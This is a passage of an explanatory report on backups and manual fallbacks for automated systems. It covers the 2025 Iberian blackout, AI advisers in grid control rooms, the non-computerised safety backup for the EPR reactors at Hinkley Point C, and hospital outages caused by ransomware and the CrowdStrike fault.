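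At 12:32:00, the voltage began to rise in many places. About 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at the time, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), and operators could not connect the rest quickly enough. At 12:32:57, high voltage disconnected a transformer near Granada, and the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation. Operators had 57 seconds before that to notice the rise, choose which reactors to use and connect them.

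The lost plants had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and disconnected more plants. Another 727 megawatts of generation was lost at 12:33:16 near Badajoz, followed within two seconds by 928 megawatts across several provinces. Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe at 12:33:19. The last link to France disconnected at 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the failure near Granada. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025), an engineering paper that reproduced the collapse on a standard test grid, also gives the cascade's length as about 30 seconds.

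People and machines each controlled part of what happened:

| Control | Manual or automatic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Measures against the swings | Decided by operators | Calmed the swings but raised the voltage |
| Shunt reactors | Manual | About 42% of capacity unused when the voltage rose |
| Reactive power from wind and solar plants | Automatic, in fixed proportion to output | Absorption fell when output fell |
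| Protection at power plants | Automatic | Disconnected plants, some of them too early |
| Emergency disconnection of customers | Automatic | Worked as designed but did not stop the collapse |

### Whether manual control was to blame

The panel listed slow manual control of the reactors among the causes of the blackout, and its simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. A review by EPRI, an American electricity research institute, also found that automatic switching of such equipment was not widespread in Spain. Two generating companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, sponsored that review and would benefit if the grid operator were blamed, but the panel made the same criticism. Operators also lacked a live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and the amount generators supplied, according to pv magazine, so even a very quick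 operator would have had incomplete information.

The reactors were one of several causes, and the panel did not call any of them decisive. Only ten conventional power stations were continuously adjusting their reactive power to control the voltage, and few of them were in the south, where the cascade began. Several large generators met their reactive-power targets less than 75 percent of the time and faced no financial penalty for missing them.

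Some of the automation made matters worse. Spanish rules tied the reactive power of wind and solar plants to their output, so when a plant produced less power, it also absorbed less reactive power, even if the voltage was already too high. Protection at some plants disconnected them at a lower voltage than the rules specified, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. The rules also left little margin, because Spain's main grid could reach 435 kilovolts at times, compared with 420 elsewhere in Europe, and plants only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440. Each device was set up to protect its own plant, but together they disconnected the equipment that was holding the voltage down.

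The frequency formula explains why people cannot replace governors, but a grid can also collapse through its voltage. In the Iberian blackout, the emergency disconnection of customers did not help because engineers had designed it for a shortage of generation, which appears as a low frequency. Disconnecting customers also lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. More inertia would not have saved the grid either. Red Eléctrica noted that inertia that day was above the recommended level, and UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that even much higher inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe.

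One of the panel's recommendations is that grid operators put shunt reactors under automatic control, because people proved too slow. This would add automation rather than remove it, but it doesn't require AI. An ordinary controller could connect a reactor whenever the voltage stayed above a fixed limit for a few seconds. Engineers would have to choose the delay carefully, because transformers that adjust voltage automatically already wait on purpose to avoid needless switching. If the delay were too long, automatic reactors could also connect too late.

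### Rebuilding a dead grid

Operators had hours to restart the grid. They used two methods, which Power Magazine calls bottom-up and top-down. In the first, a power station that can start without outside electricity supplies a small area, and operators gradually add customers and generators until they can join that area to others. In the second, they bring in power from grids that are still working, in this case those of France and Morocco. Several bottom-up attempts failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to supply these regions from neighbouring ones. Portugal's transmission grid was fully back at 12.22 am and Spain's at about 4 am, more than 15 hours after the collapse.

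The frequency formula shows why small restored areas are fragile. Suppose operators reconnect a neighbourhood that uses 20 megawatts, and H is 4 seconds. On a grid with 30,000 megawatts of generation, the frequency would fall by about 0.004 Hz a second before the governors responded. In a restored area with only 200 megawatts, the neighbourhood would use 10 percent of generation, and the frequency would fall by about 0.63 Hz a second. Operators can therefore choose each step of a restart themselves, but they still need automatic governors to keep the area stable while they carry it out.

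Uncontrolled solar generation made these areas harder to stabilise in 2025. Some power stations meant to restart the grid had trouble starting, and telephone systems failed at distribution companies and generators, although the transmission operators' systems kept working. The panel recommended realistic restart tests every three years, joint training at least as often, and at least 24 hours of voice communication that does not depend on public networks. It also asked for more automation in voltage control.

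### AI models in control rooms

Grid operators are adding AI to slower tasks, where people still have time to check it. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning that improves forecasts and gives operators real-time recommendations. EPRI (2026) has built a tool called aLLarMa that picks out the most urgent control-room alarms and answers questions about them in plain English. Anyone can test it for free, but that doesn't show that control rooms rely on it. Utility Dive reports on AI demonstrations at utilities and on worries that AI could bypass human decisions. Marc Spieler, a manager at the chipmaker Nvidia, told the publication that humans would stay in the loop for now.

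None of these accounts describes an AI model that opens breakers or instructs power stations by itself. Outside the control room, however, some owners of large batteries use machine-learning software to decide when to charge and discharge them. A grid operator could therefore keep AI out of its own control room and still depend on equipment that other companies control with AI.

Forecasting is the easiest of these uses to withdraw. Suppose a grid operator expects 20,000 megawatts from wind and solar plants, and going back to an older forecast raises the typical error from 3 to 5 percent. The operator then needs roughly 400 megawatts of extra reserve. This costs money every day, but supply continues. The greater risk is that nobody notices a badly wrong AI forecast until evening, when the reserves are too small and slow power stations have no time to start.

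Advice about alarms is riskier because it affects what the operator knows. If a model ranks a vital alarm too low, the operator may miss it, as FirstEnergy's operators missed their failing lines in 2003. A plain list of alarms from separate software would limit this danger if someone still reads it. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a constant stream of AI alerts and suggestions can also overload operators during an emergency.

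The case for AI is currently weakest in direct control of the grid. Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation where people are "physically too slow to act", such as in stopping a cascade of electrical failures. Speed is a good reason to automate, but relays and governors are already fast and follow rules that engineers can check. An AI model would have to outperform them. No person could overrule it in time, so only fixed limits in separate equipment could contain its mistakes. A model trained on past data would also have been poorly prepared for the Iberian blackout of April 2025, because Europe had no record of a similar one.

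NERC's mandatory standards cover human authority and fallback in general terms. They require certified operators in real-time control positions, but they do not require a person to approve each automatic action, which would be impossible for a relay. Transmission operators must also plan for the loss of their main control centre, be able to get backup arrangements fully working within two hours, and test the plan every year. Guidance from CISA and its partners goes further on AI and calls for a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. Other official guidance covers running in isolation from outside networks.

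A second control centre that runs the same programs as the first has the same flaws, as the backup for Britain's flight-plan software did. An AI adviser used in both centres would add another shared flaw. Thapa and colleagues point out that utilities have only short windows for testing because their systems run continuously. The yearly test of the backup centre is one such window, but it would show whether operators can manage without an AI adviser only if the company kept the adviser off throughout the test.

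## Backup systems that contain no software

Engineers can keep a backup from sharing the main system's software faults by writing a different program for it or by building it from wiring, relays and mechanical parts. The nuclear industry has argued over this choice for decades, and the most detailed reasoning comes from a British dispute about the EPR reactor. The main systems in the cases below run conventional software that does not learn from data.

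### Why two different programs can fail together

Two teams that write programs separately usually start from the same description of the task, so if the description leaves out a case, both programs will leave it out. The teams may also use the same operating system or chip, so that one weakness lets an attacker into both programs.

Even without a shared flaw of that kind, programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of an anti-missile program from one specification, without consulting each other. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million test inputs. Most versions rarely failed, but at least two failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, far more than chance would produce.

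Even a small overlap between the failures of a protection program and its backup makes it much more likely that both fail together. Suppose the program fails once in 100,000 demands and the backup once in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a billion demands. If just 1 percent of the program's failures also disable the backup, both fail about once in 10 million demands, a hundred times as often. Improving the backup program would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared failures.

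A relay fails when its coil burns out or its contacts weld or corrode, and a mechanical stop fails when the metal breaks. Neither a programming error nor new code sent by an intruder can cause these failures.

However, engineers can wire a bad rule into relays as easily as they can program it. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) traces the failures of modern aircraft to wrong or incomplete safety requirements, and none to software that failed to meet its specification. One of its examples is MCAS on the 737 MAX, which pushed the nose down when a single sensor gave a high reading. A relay circuit that did the same would have been just as dangerous. A backup without software therefore protects against mistakes in the requirements only if someone works out its requirements from scratch.

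### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a 1980s radiotherapy machine built by the Canadian company AECL, provides something close to a controlled comparison. It could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, at about a hundred times the intensity used for electron treatment. If the target was out of place, the full beam could reach the patient.

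AECL's Therac-20 radiation therapy machine had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to stop the beam in unsafe conditions. AECL left most of this hardware out of its successor, the Therac-25, and relied on software for the same checks. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died from their injuries.

"An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents" (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes two accidents with the radiation therapy machine at a hospital in Tyler, Texas. In both, the operator corrected the treatment type within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The screen showed the right treatment, but the machine was not set up for it. The software of an earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same fault. When students at a teaching hospital triggered it, the protective circuits blew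 fuses and no patient received an overdose.

The missing hardware was one of several causes. Operators had learned to dismiss the Therac-25's cryptic error messages, and AECL was slow to believe the first reports. But the software fault that was fatal on the Therac-25 was harmless on a machine with hardware protection. The eventual repairs included independent hardware that could shut off the beam.

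### The British objection to the EPR

The EPR is a large pressurised water reactor designed by the French companies AREVA and EDF. EDF is building two at Hinkley Point C in Somerset. If conditions in a reactor become dangerous, its protection system triggers a reactor trip, dropping control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction within seconds. The fuel still gives off about 6 percent of its full-power heat at first, so the protection system also has to start emergency cooling.

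In the original British design, a computer system called Teleperm XS provided this protection, and another called SPPA-T2000 backed it up. Nuclear inspectors at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) objected in April 2009. HSE's *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture Regulatory Issue RI-UKEPR-002* (2009) points out that one company had originally developed both systems and that the design linked them closely. Less critical systems could also send signals that changed the behaviour of the most critical ones. British practice was usually to let information flow only out of a safety system.

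The inspectors' main difficulty was with the claimed failure rates. EDF and AREVA claimed that the main system would fail once in 100,000 demands and the backup once in 10,000, or once in a billion for the pair. Nuclear standards normally limited such claims to once in 10,000 for a single system. The companies claimed that limit for the backup although, as far as HSE knew, its developer had not followed the nuclear standards for protection systems.

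Testing could not easily show that the software was reliable enough. To be 95 percent confident that a program fails less than once in 10,000 demands, engineers need about 30,000 realistic tests in a row without a failure. For once in 100,000, they need about 300,000. EDF and AREVA also could not have claimed much lower reliability, because by their own calculations that would have brought the estimated risk close to or above HSE's limits.

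HSE compared EDF and AREVA's design with Sizewell B, a British reactor with one computerised protection system and one built from hardware. Sizewell B's owners claimed that, for the most frequent faults, the two systems together would fail once in 10 million demands. EDF and AREVA claimed that their two computerised systems would fail a hundred times less often. HSE suggested adding a hardware backup and noted that the EPR at Olkiluoto in Finland was to have one, which implied that the cost was reasonable.

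In November 2009 the British, French and Finnish regulators jointly declared that the EPR's original design did not make the safety systems independent enough of the control systems (ASN, *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor*, 2009). The Finnish regulator had first raised the issue in December 2008, according to World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems*. EDF and AREVA agreed to change the design, and in Britain HSE welcomed their proposal for a backup without computers.

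The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over HSE's nuclear work in 2011, accepted the revised design in December 2012. ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) lists the new backup among four main changes. The others were lower reliability claims for the computers, one-way communication from the protection system, and displays and manual controls of the highest safety class.

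### What the non-computerised system can do

The new backup, called the Non-Computerised Safety System, has to bring the reactor to a stable, harmless state if every computerised control fails. It is much simpler than the systems it backs up and can't run the plant at power. According to EDF and AREVA's *PCSR* (2012), a safety report written before construction, the backup can trip the reactor and the turbine automatically and start some of the emergency safety equipment. Operators then use conventional switches and indicators to keep the plant stable until the computers are working again.

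The backup system has four sets of circuits, each in a separate electrical division, so that one fire or power failure should not disable them all. Hardwired logic compares measurements with limits and combines signals from the four divisions. The backup sends status reports to a computer over a one-way link, so a software fault in the computer can't reach the logic that trips the reactor.

Removing software from the backup's logic did not make its inputs and outputs fully independent of the computers. In the 2012 design, the same equipment prepared sensor signals for both the backup and the computers. A fault in that equipment could have given both false readings, like the stuck chlorine sensor at the waterworks. ONR's 2013 assessment mentions proposals to use different types of signal-conditioning equipment and different modules for sending commands to pumps and valves.

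The French solution kept more software. At Flamanville, where the design was further advanced, EDF duplicated some safety functions between the two existing computer systems:

| Reactor | Backup for the main computerised protection | Backup logic free of software? |
|---|---|---|
| Sizewell B, UK | Hardware-based second protection system | Yes |
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | Hardwired backup | Yes |
| Hinkley Point C, UK | Non-Computerised Safety System | Yes |
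| Flamanville 3, France | Some safety functions duplicated between two computer systems | No |

ONR (2024) considers that the French regulator achieved a similar outcome. Operating records are unlikely to show which approach is safer, because the difference concerns failures that may happen less than once in a million demands.

### What the backup cost

The price of the backup is uncertain. After EDF blamed British regulations for 7,000 design changes at Hinkley Point C, ONR reviewed its own influence on the project but gave no figure for the backup. It acknowledged that the backup needed substantial design, testing and approval work, plus extra building space and cooling, and that this was more work than EDF and AREVA had expected. BEC Business Cluster's *Hinkley Point C* calls the system "very expensive to design, develop and test". Soft Machines' *Ownership, Control, National capability*,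 a blog post about a 2025 government review, puts the extra control systems at "hundreds of millions". That may be the right order of magnitude, but the figure is second-hand and may cover more than this backup.

It is easier to put an upper limit on some of the construction cost. According to ONR, the control and ventilation changes together added an estimated 2 percent at most to the concrete in the main civil works. This included an extra floor on two of the four buildings that house safety equipment, and redesigning those buildings was a bigger job than pouring the concrete.

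Watt-Logic, an energy blog, argues that the backup was among the most costly changes and largely unnecessary, because modern nuclear controls have no connection to outside networks. It also claims that the French and Finnish regulators had already approved the design, but the joint statement of 2009 shows that both had found the same weakness. Isolation from outside networks also does not protect against programming errors already present when the system leaves the factory, which were the original reason for the backup.

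Protection against cyberattack later became another argument for the backup. ONR now considers it a compelling reason on its own, and suggests that EDF may save money over the plant's life because the computers need less elaborate security. But ONR was defending its own decision, and it gives no calculation of the saving. Still, EDF never argued that the cost was grossly out of proportion to the benefit, though British law allowed it to.

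The backup also took a long time to develop, and was still in factory testing in September 2024, about fifteen years after EDF and AREVA proposed it. ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2024) explains that its hardware platform, UNICORN, was the first of its kind and designed specifically for this plant. The inspector was satisfied with the arrangements but found a problem in a software tool that generated checksums to keep track of test documents, which shows that a system without software can still depend on software during design and testing.

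### How American policy changed

In a 1993 policy, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told applicants to analyse every accident in the plant's safety case as if a shared fault had disabled the digital protection system. If the fault could disable a safety function, the plant needed another way to perform that function or a suitable substitute, which the same fault was unlikely to affect. The control room also needed independent displays and manual controls for the most critical functions.

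American policy did not require a backup without software. A sufficiently different computer could qualify, and so could equipment below the highest safety class if its quality was good enough. An operator could also do the job by hand if the analysis showed there was time. The policy was more flexible than the solution at Hinkley Point C, but applicants still had to deal with the shared failure, however unlikely they thought it was.

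The NRC relaxed this in May 2023. Applicants may now use risk estimates to decide how much protection they need against a possible shared fault, which in some cases lets them leave out a separate automatic backup. They may also propose an alternative to the independent displays and controls if the plant would be equally safe.

The case for the change is that a fixed rule can make owners spend heavily on preventing failures that would do little harm, and can discourage them from replacing worn-out analogue equipment. However, a risk estimate needs a probability for the shared software fault, and the British inspectors thought nobody could justify that number at the levels claimed for the EPR. The new policy therefore works best where the consequences are small enough that the risk is acceptable even with a pessimistic probability.

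### Analogue controls for the power grid

In 2016, US Senators Angus King and James Risch proposed research into analogue and human-operated controls for the electricity grid, partly in response to the manual recovery in Ukraine. Congress adopted the plan in December 2019 as part of the annual defence act.

The law ordered a two-year pilot programme, Securing Energy Infrastructure, at the national laboratories, and utilities could volunteer to take part. The laboratories were to look for new kinds of weakness in control systems and evaluate ways to isolate the most critical equipment, including analogue devices, purpose-built controls and physical controls. The Senate's bill had proposed $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group and its report, very small sums for a problem that affects the whole American grid.

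In 2022 the programme's task force published a list of 20 categories of weakness in industrial control systems. That June, the Department of Energy published the national engineering strategy that the law also required. The strategy encourages engineers to consider cyberattacks from the start of a design and to use physical measures that limit the damage. Neither document reports a field trial, so we can't tell from them how well an analogue substitute would perform on a working grid or what it would cost.

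In his 2014 report *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit*, former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig proposed more broadly that the United States give up some of the benefits of digital technology in the systems its security depends on. Owners would remove functions they could do without, because every function adds code that an attacker might exploit. They would also place people or non-digital devices at critical points, so that a successful intruder could not control the whole process. Deciding which functions to remove is difficult because each was added for a reason.

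Idaho National Laboratory's method for setting priorities, consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering, starts with the few events that an organisation could not tolerate. Engineers then map the equipment, people and suppliers involved, work out how an attacker could cause each event, and change the design to prevent it or limit the harm.

At the hypothetical waterworks, one such event would be a massive chlorine overdose. The utility could fit a feeder that physically cannot deliver more than 1,600 grams an hour. At the usual flow of 400 cubic metres an hour, this would limit the dose to 4 milligrams per litre, regardless of any software command. If the flow fell by half, the same feeder could deliver 8 milligrams per litre, so the utility would also need a hardwired switch to cut the feed at low flow. Neither device would help if an attacker turned the chlorine off, so the utility would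 need a separate alarm or a hand test to detect that.

Adding physical limits is more practical than replacing all digital controls, because the utility keeps its ordinary controller and pays for a limit only where the worst possible outcome justifies the cost.

### What analogue equipment does badly

In equipment without software, capacitors dry out, relay contacts corrode, and analogue circuits drift from their settings until a technician recalibrates them. Suppliers stop making the parts, and technicians who understand the equipment retire. A platform designed for one power station has few other customers to keep its supplier in business.

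Digital equipment also becomes obsolete. Before construction of the Hinkley Point C reactors began, ONR required EDF and AREVA to revise their safety case because the original version of SPPA-T2000 had become obsolete. Software also needs updates and security checks that a relay doesn't. Analogue equipment therefore doesn't always cost more to maintain, and an owner has to compare the two.

Hidden faults are a more serious weakness. Computerised protection can test itself continuously, while a relay with a corroded contact may look normal until someone needs it. If a backup develops a hidden fault once in 500 years on average and staff test it once a year, each fault lasts an average of six months before they find it, so the backup fails about once in 1,000 demands. Monthly tests reduce this to about once in 12,000, but they take staff time, and a mistake during a test can cause trouble.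 The Hinkley Point C backup uses a clock signal to reveal some failures during normal operation, according to EDF and AREVA, but staff still have to test it.

A backup can also trip a healthy reactor. Suppose each of four channels has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending a false trip signal at a given moment. If a signal from any single channel could trip the reactor, the chance of a needless trip would be about 4 in 1,000. Requiring signals from two channels would reduce that to about 6 in a million, and the reactor would still trip in a real emergency unless three channels failed. These figures again assume that the channels fail independently.

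Designers make a similar compromise with power supplies. A circuit that trips the reactor when it loses power is safe but may cause needless trips. The final outputs of the Hinkley Point C backup need power to act, which avoids such trips but means the backup cannot work without electricity. Each division therefore has two power supplies.

Finally, operators have less information when they rely on the backup, because it replaces their usual computer screens with a limited set of indicators and switches. These are enough to keep a tripped reactor stable if the operators have practised with them, but they would be poor tools for investigating why the computers failed.

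### What nuclear regulators have written about AI

Nuclear regulators have started to consider AI, but mostly in general terms. In September 2024 the British, American and Canadian regulators published non-binding joint principles for developers of AI systems in nuclear applications. The regulators advise developers to consider what happens if the AI fails and how autonomous it is, and to keep using established safety engineering where it applies. The 2024 to 2025 annual report of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation describes sandboxing, in which the regulator and others in the industry consider how AI could be introduced and regulated before anyone relies on it.

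The reasoning behind the EPR decision would apply even more strongly to an AI model. The British inspectors doubted very high reliability claims even for conventional programs, whose instructions engineers can inspect line by line. Engineers can't inspect a learned model this way, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby want simple guards around it. They also suggest, as an alternative, adding a different second system, but warn that its benefit is hard to measure because its failures may not be independent of the first system's.

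A simple guard suits a reactor well because a few measurements of temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity show whether the reactor is safe. If an AI model made a mistake while adjusting the power, hardwired protection could shut down the reactor without any information about the model. The protection would help less if staff postponed maintenance on the advice of an AI planning tool. If they tested the backup every two years instead of every year, a fault would stay hidden twice as long on average, and the backup would be twice as likely to fail when needed.

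## Hospitals working without their computers

Hospitals that lose their electronic records can keep treating patients with paper forms, telephones and people to carry blood samples, but they treat fewer patients and lose many automatic checks. Cyberattacks and a faulty software update have forced hundreds of hospitals to work this way, and researchers have measured some of the harm. Nearly all of the lost systems were ordinary software, not AI. Hospitals have also chosen to switch off individual AI tools, but there is little evidence on what happened to patients afterwards.

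### Forms, runners and old copies

Suppose an elderly woman comes to the emergency department with an infection on the first evening of an outage. A clerk writes her details on a paper chart and a wristband. The doctor orders blood tests on a form, a nurse labels the tubes by hand, and a runner takes them to the laboratory. The analysers may still work, but they can't send results to the ward, so a technician prints each result and a runner carries it back. The doctor then writes a prescription, a pharmacist reads the handwriting, and a nurse ticks off each dose on a chart by the bed.

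Delivering laboratory results by hand takes more people. If a laboratory issues 1,200 results a day and a runner delivers ten at a time in a 12-minute round trip, the deliveries take 24 hours of walking a day. Keeping one runner on duty around the clock takes about five employees, the same number needed to staff one post at an electricity substation. Doctors also wait longer, because a result that used to reach their screens within seconds may sit in the laboratory until the next trip.

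Many hospitals keep a read-only copy of the records on separate computers, where staff can look up each patient's medicines, allergies and recent results. The copy goes out of date as soon as doctors start changing treatment on paper. It also has to be well separated from the main system, or an attacker may lock both with ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's systems until the victim pays. *Hacked to Pieces?*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, quotes an employee of the hospital chain Universal Health Services who had "no access to any patient files, history, nothing" during a ransomware attack in 2020.

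Hospitals reduce their workload by turning patients away. *When all computers shut down* describes a 2021 cyberattack on Hillel Yaffe Medical Center in Israel. Managers stopped planned operations and invasive procedures until they were sure that the ventilators, intensive-care monitors and operating rooms were undamaged. When they could, ambulance crews took patients with mild and moderate injuries to other hospitals, and Hillel Yaffe transferred some of its own patients. Staff can still be overwhelmed by the patients who remain. During a 2022 attack on another American chain, CommonSpirit Health, emergency nurses at one hospital reportedly called 911 for help because they could not cope.

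Once the computers are working again, staff have to type in what they wrote on paper. If a hospital has 300 inpatients, an outage lasts three weeks, and each day of a patient's care takes 20 minutes to enter, the backlog is 2,100 hours, enough work for about 13 people full time for four weeks. Until they finish, the records are incomplete, and so are any automatic checks that depend on them.

### The checks that disappear

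Suppose the woman with the infection takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and the doctor prescribes co-trimoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. An electronic ordering system would normally warn of the risk of bleeding. With paper orders, the doctor or pharmacist has to remember the interaction and know that she takes warfarin, which may be recorded only in the locked system.

Similar checks look for allergies, duplicate prescriptions and doses that are too high for a patient with weak kidneys. Barcode scanners, which confirm that a nurse has the right medicine for the right patient, also depend on the record. SecureWorld (2024) adds that nurses may lose remote monitoring and miss a critical change in a patient's condition. An AI model that reads the record also stops working, so an outage removes both the AI and the older checks.

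When their computers are down, hospitals use paper routines called downtime procedures. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research that links working under these procedures to more medical errors. They add that hospitals often prepare the procedures poorly, but acknowledge a lack of general data on how much harm patients suffer as a result.

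### Deaths during ransomware attacks

The best measurement of that harm comes from attacks on American hospitals. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) is the final version of a working paper by McGlave and colleagues. The working paper matched 74 ransomware attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021 with claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over.

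Attackers tended to hit busier and less rural hospitals, so comparing attacked hospitals with the rest would be misleading. The researchers compared the change at each attacked hospital with the change over the same weeks at hospitals elsewhere in the state. They then repeated the comparison using hospitals that were attacked more than five weeks later. This works if the timing of an attack is close to random. Consistent with this, patient numbers, revenue and death rates did not change unusually in the weeks before an attack.

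In the first week of a ransomware attack, the number of patients at a hospital fell by 17 to 24 percent, then recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34 to 38 percent. The researchers focused on this group because a hospital can choose whom to admit after an attack, which could change its death rate even if care stayed the same. SecureWorld puts the death rate for Medicare inpatients at about 3 in 100 normally and about 4 in 100 during an attack, which would mean two more deaths in a hospital with 200 such patients.

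The size of the increase is less certain than the published range implies. In the working paper, the increase was 21 percent compared with other hospitals in the state, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7 percent of the time. Compared with hospitals attacked later, the increase was 36 percent. McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so some of the patients who died in hospital may have been close to death anyway.

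Two patterns suggest that the effect is real. Deaths rose more, by 36 to 55 percent, in the 31 attacks where news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care. They also rose more, by 62 to 73 percent, among Black patients, which fits other research showing that Black patients suffer more when hospitals are under strain.

The attack on Universal Health Services affected more than 200 facilities. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) reports that it cost the company $67 million. McGlave and colleagues estimate that an attack costs an average hospital about $1.5 million in revenue, or 0.7 percent of its annual total, not counting the cost of investigators and lawyers. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* puts the average cost of a successful attack much higher, at $10 million, with more than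 24 days of downtime.

### Pressure on neighbouring hospitals

McGlave and colleagues found that nearby hospitals handled nearly all of the emergency visits displaced by attacks. Attacks hit only about 4 percent of American hospitals during the study period but affected about a quarter of hospital regions.

Dameff and colleagues measured the pressure in San Diego, where ransomware disrupted four hospitals for four weeks in May 2021. They studied two emergency departments run by a different organisation, whose computers still worked:

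| Measure at the two neighbouring departments | Four weeks before | Four weeks of the attack | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Arrivals by ambulance | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment room | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

The study had no comparison city, and visits stayed above their earlier level after the attack ended, so something else may have caused part of the increase. Ambulance arrivals jumped and then partly fell back, which is harder to explain without the attack. Staff handled the extra stroke patients well, and the typical time from arrival to brain scan did not increase.

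Other urgent patients may have done worse. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a systematic review, cites research by Pham and colleagues on people whose hearts had stopped before they reached hospital. At hospitals next to an attacked one, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40 percent to 4.5 percent. The 4.5 percent figure may be based on few patients, since it could mean one survivor among 22.

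McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths among Medicare inpatients at neighbouring hospitals. Both findings could be right, because a delay of a few minutes matters greatly in a cardiac arrest but very little for most of the inpatients in the national average.

### The CrowdStrike fault

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update with a programming error that crashed Windows computers. It hit hospitals across the United States at the same time because many had bought the same security software. Engineers could not send the fix over the internet, so they had to repair each affected computer by hand. At ten minutes per computer, 40 technicians would need about 21 hours to repair 5,000 computers.

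Tully and colleagues had been scanning hospitals' internet addresses every few hours for a project to detect ransomware. They counted a hospital as disrupted if far fewer of its addresses responded than usual, or if a connection for exchanging patient records stopped working. By this test, the fault disrupted 759 of the 2,232 hospitals with data, or 34 percent. Record connections stopped working at 52 organisations, which represent 299 hospitals. The scans recorded 128 such failures that day, compared with an average of six a day in the previous two weeks, so ordinary faults explain few of them.

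The researchers then examined 1,098 services that had stopped responding. They classed 239 as directly relevant to patient care, including fetal monitoring, medical images and staff access to records. More than half were either irrelevant to care, such as donation pages, or impossible to identify. Of the services whose recovery they timed, 58 percent returned within six hours and 8 percent took more than two days.

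These numbers show how widely one supplier's mistake can spread, but not how many patients it harmed. The scan was run from outside the hospitals, so it can't detect whether doctors had another way to see a record, and it misses systems behind firewalls. It also covers only organisations that use Epic Systems' record software.

### Blood tests in London

Hospitals can also lose a vital service when a supplier's computers fail, even if their own keep working. On 3 June 2024, a ransomware attack disabled much of the testing at Synnovis, which runs laboratories for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. Hospitals could not match blood quickly, so they relied more heavily on type O blood, which is safe for most patients in an emergency.

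The two most affected hospital groups had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures by 22 September, according to NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024). By then the disruption had nearly ended, with 11 postponements in the sixteenth week.

Digital Health's *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm* (2025) reports that by January 2025 officials had recorded two cases of severe harm, at least 11 of moderate harm and more than 120 of low harm. BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* reports that King's College Hospital later confirmed that one patient had died unexpectedly during the attack, and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors. BOOM's *UK Hospital Cyberattack Leads To Patient Death And Major Service Disruption* cites a later count of nearly 600 incidents. These counts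 depend on staff noticing a problem and linking it to the attack, so they probably miss some harm. They also have no comparison group, unlike the American study of deaths.

Synnovis gives a hospital that plans to work without AI a reason to examine its suppliers' systems as well as its own. If a laboratory relied on an AI model to read samples, the hospitals it serves would depend on that model even if they had banned AI on their wards.

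### Why a planned withdrawal would differ

Withdrawing AI on purpose would probably disrupt a hospital less than these outages did. They began without warning and took away records, ordering and medical images all at once. A hospital that withdraws a sepsis alert keeps all of those. It can also choose a quiet week, train its staff and bring in extra nurses first. The fall of 17 to 24 percent in patient numbers is therefore a poor estimate of the capacity lost (K in the inequality for removal) when a hospital withdraws a single AI tool.

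The length of an outage also matters. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 80 British hospitals, but defenders stopped its spread in less than a day and recovery was fairly quick. Dameff and colleagues cite a study that found no difference in deaths that week, despite fewer admissions. This suggests that a hospital could test its paper procedures for a few hours at low risk, especially if the computers stay ready nearby.

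In other ways, an outage may do less harm than a permanent withdrawal would. Staff can work extra shifts and postpone operations for three weeks, but not for three years. Neighbouring hospitals can take patients from one affected hospital, but not if every hospital in the region has lost capacity by giving up the same tool. A study of colonoscopy has also raised the possibility that staff lose the skill that the AI replaced.

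None of these studies separates the effect of losing AI from the effect of losing other computer systems. They show that hospitals depend dangerously on their computers as a whole, which supports having a tested fallback, but they provide almost no evidence on whether a particular AI model saves lives or causes deaths.

### The sepsis alert at the University of Michigan

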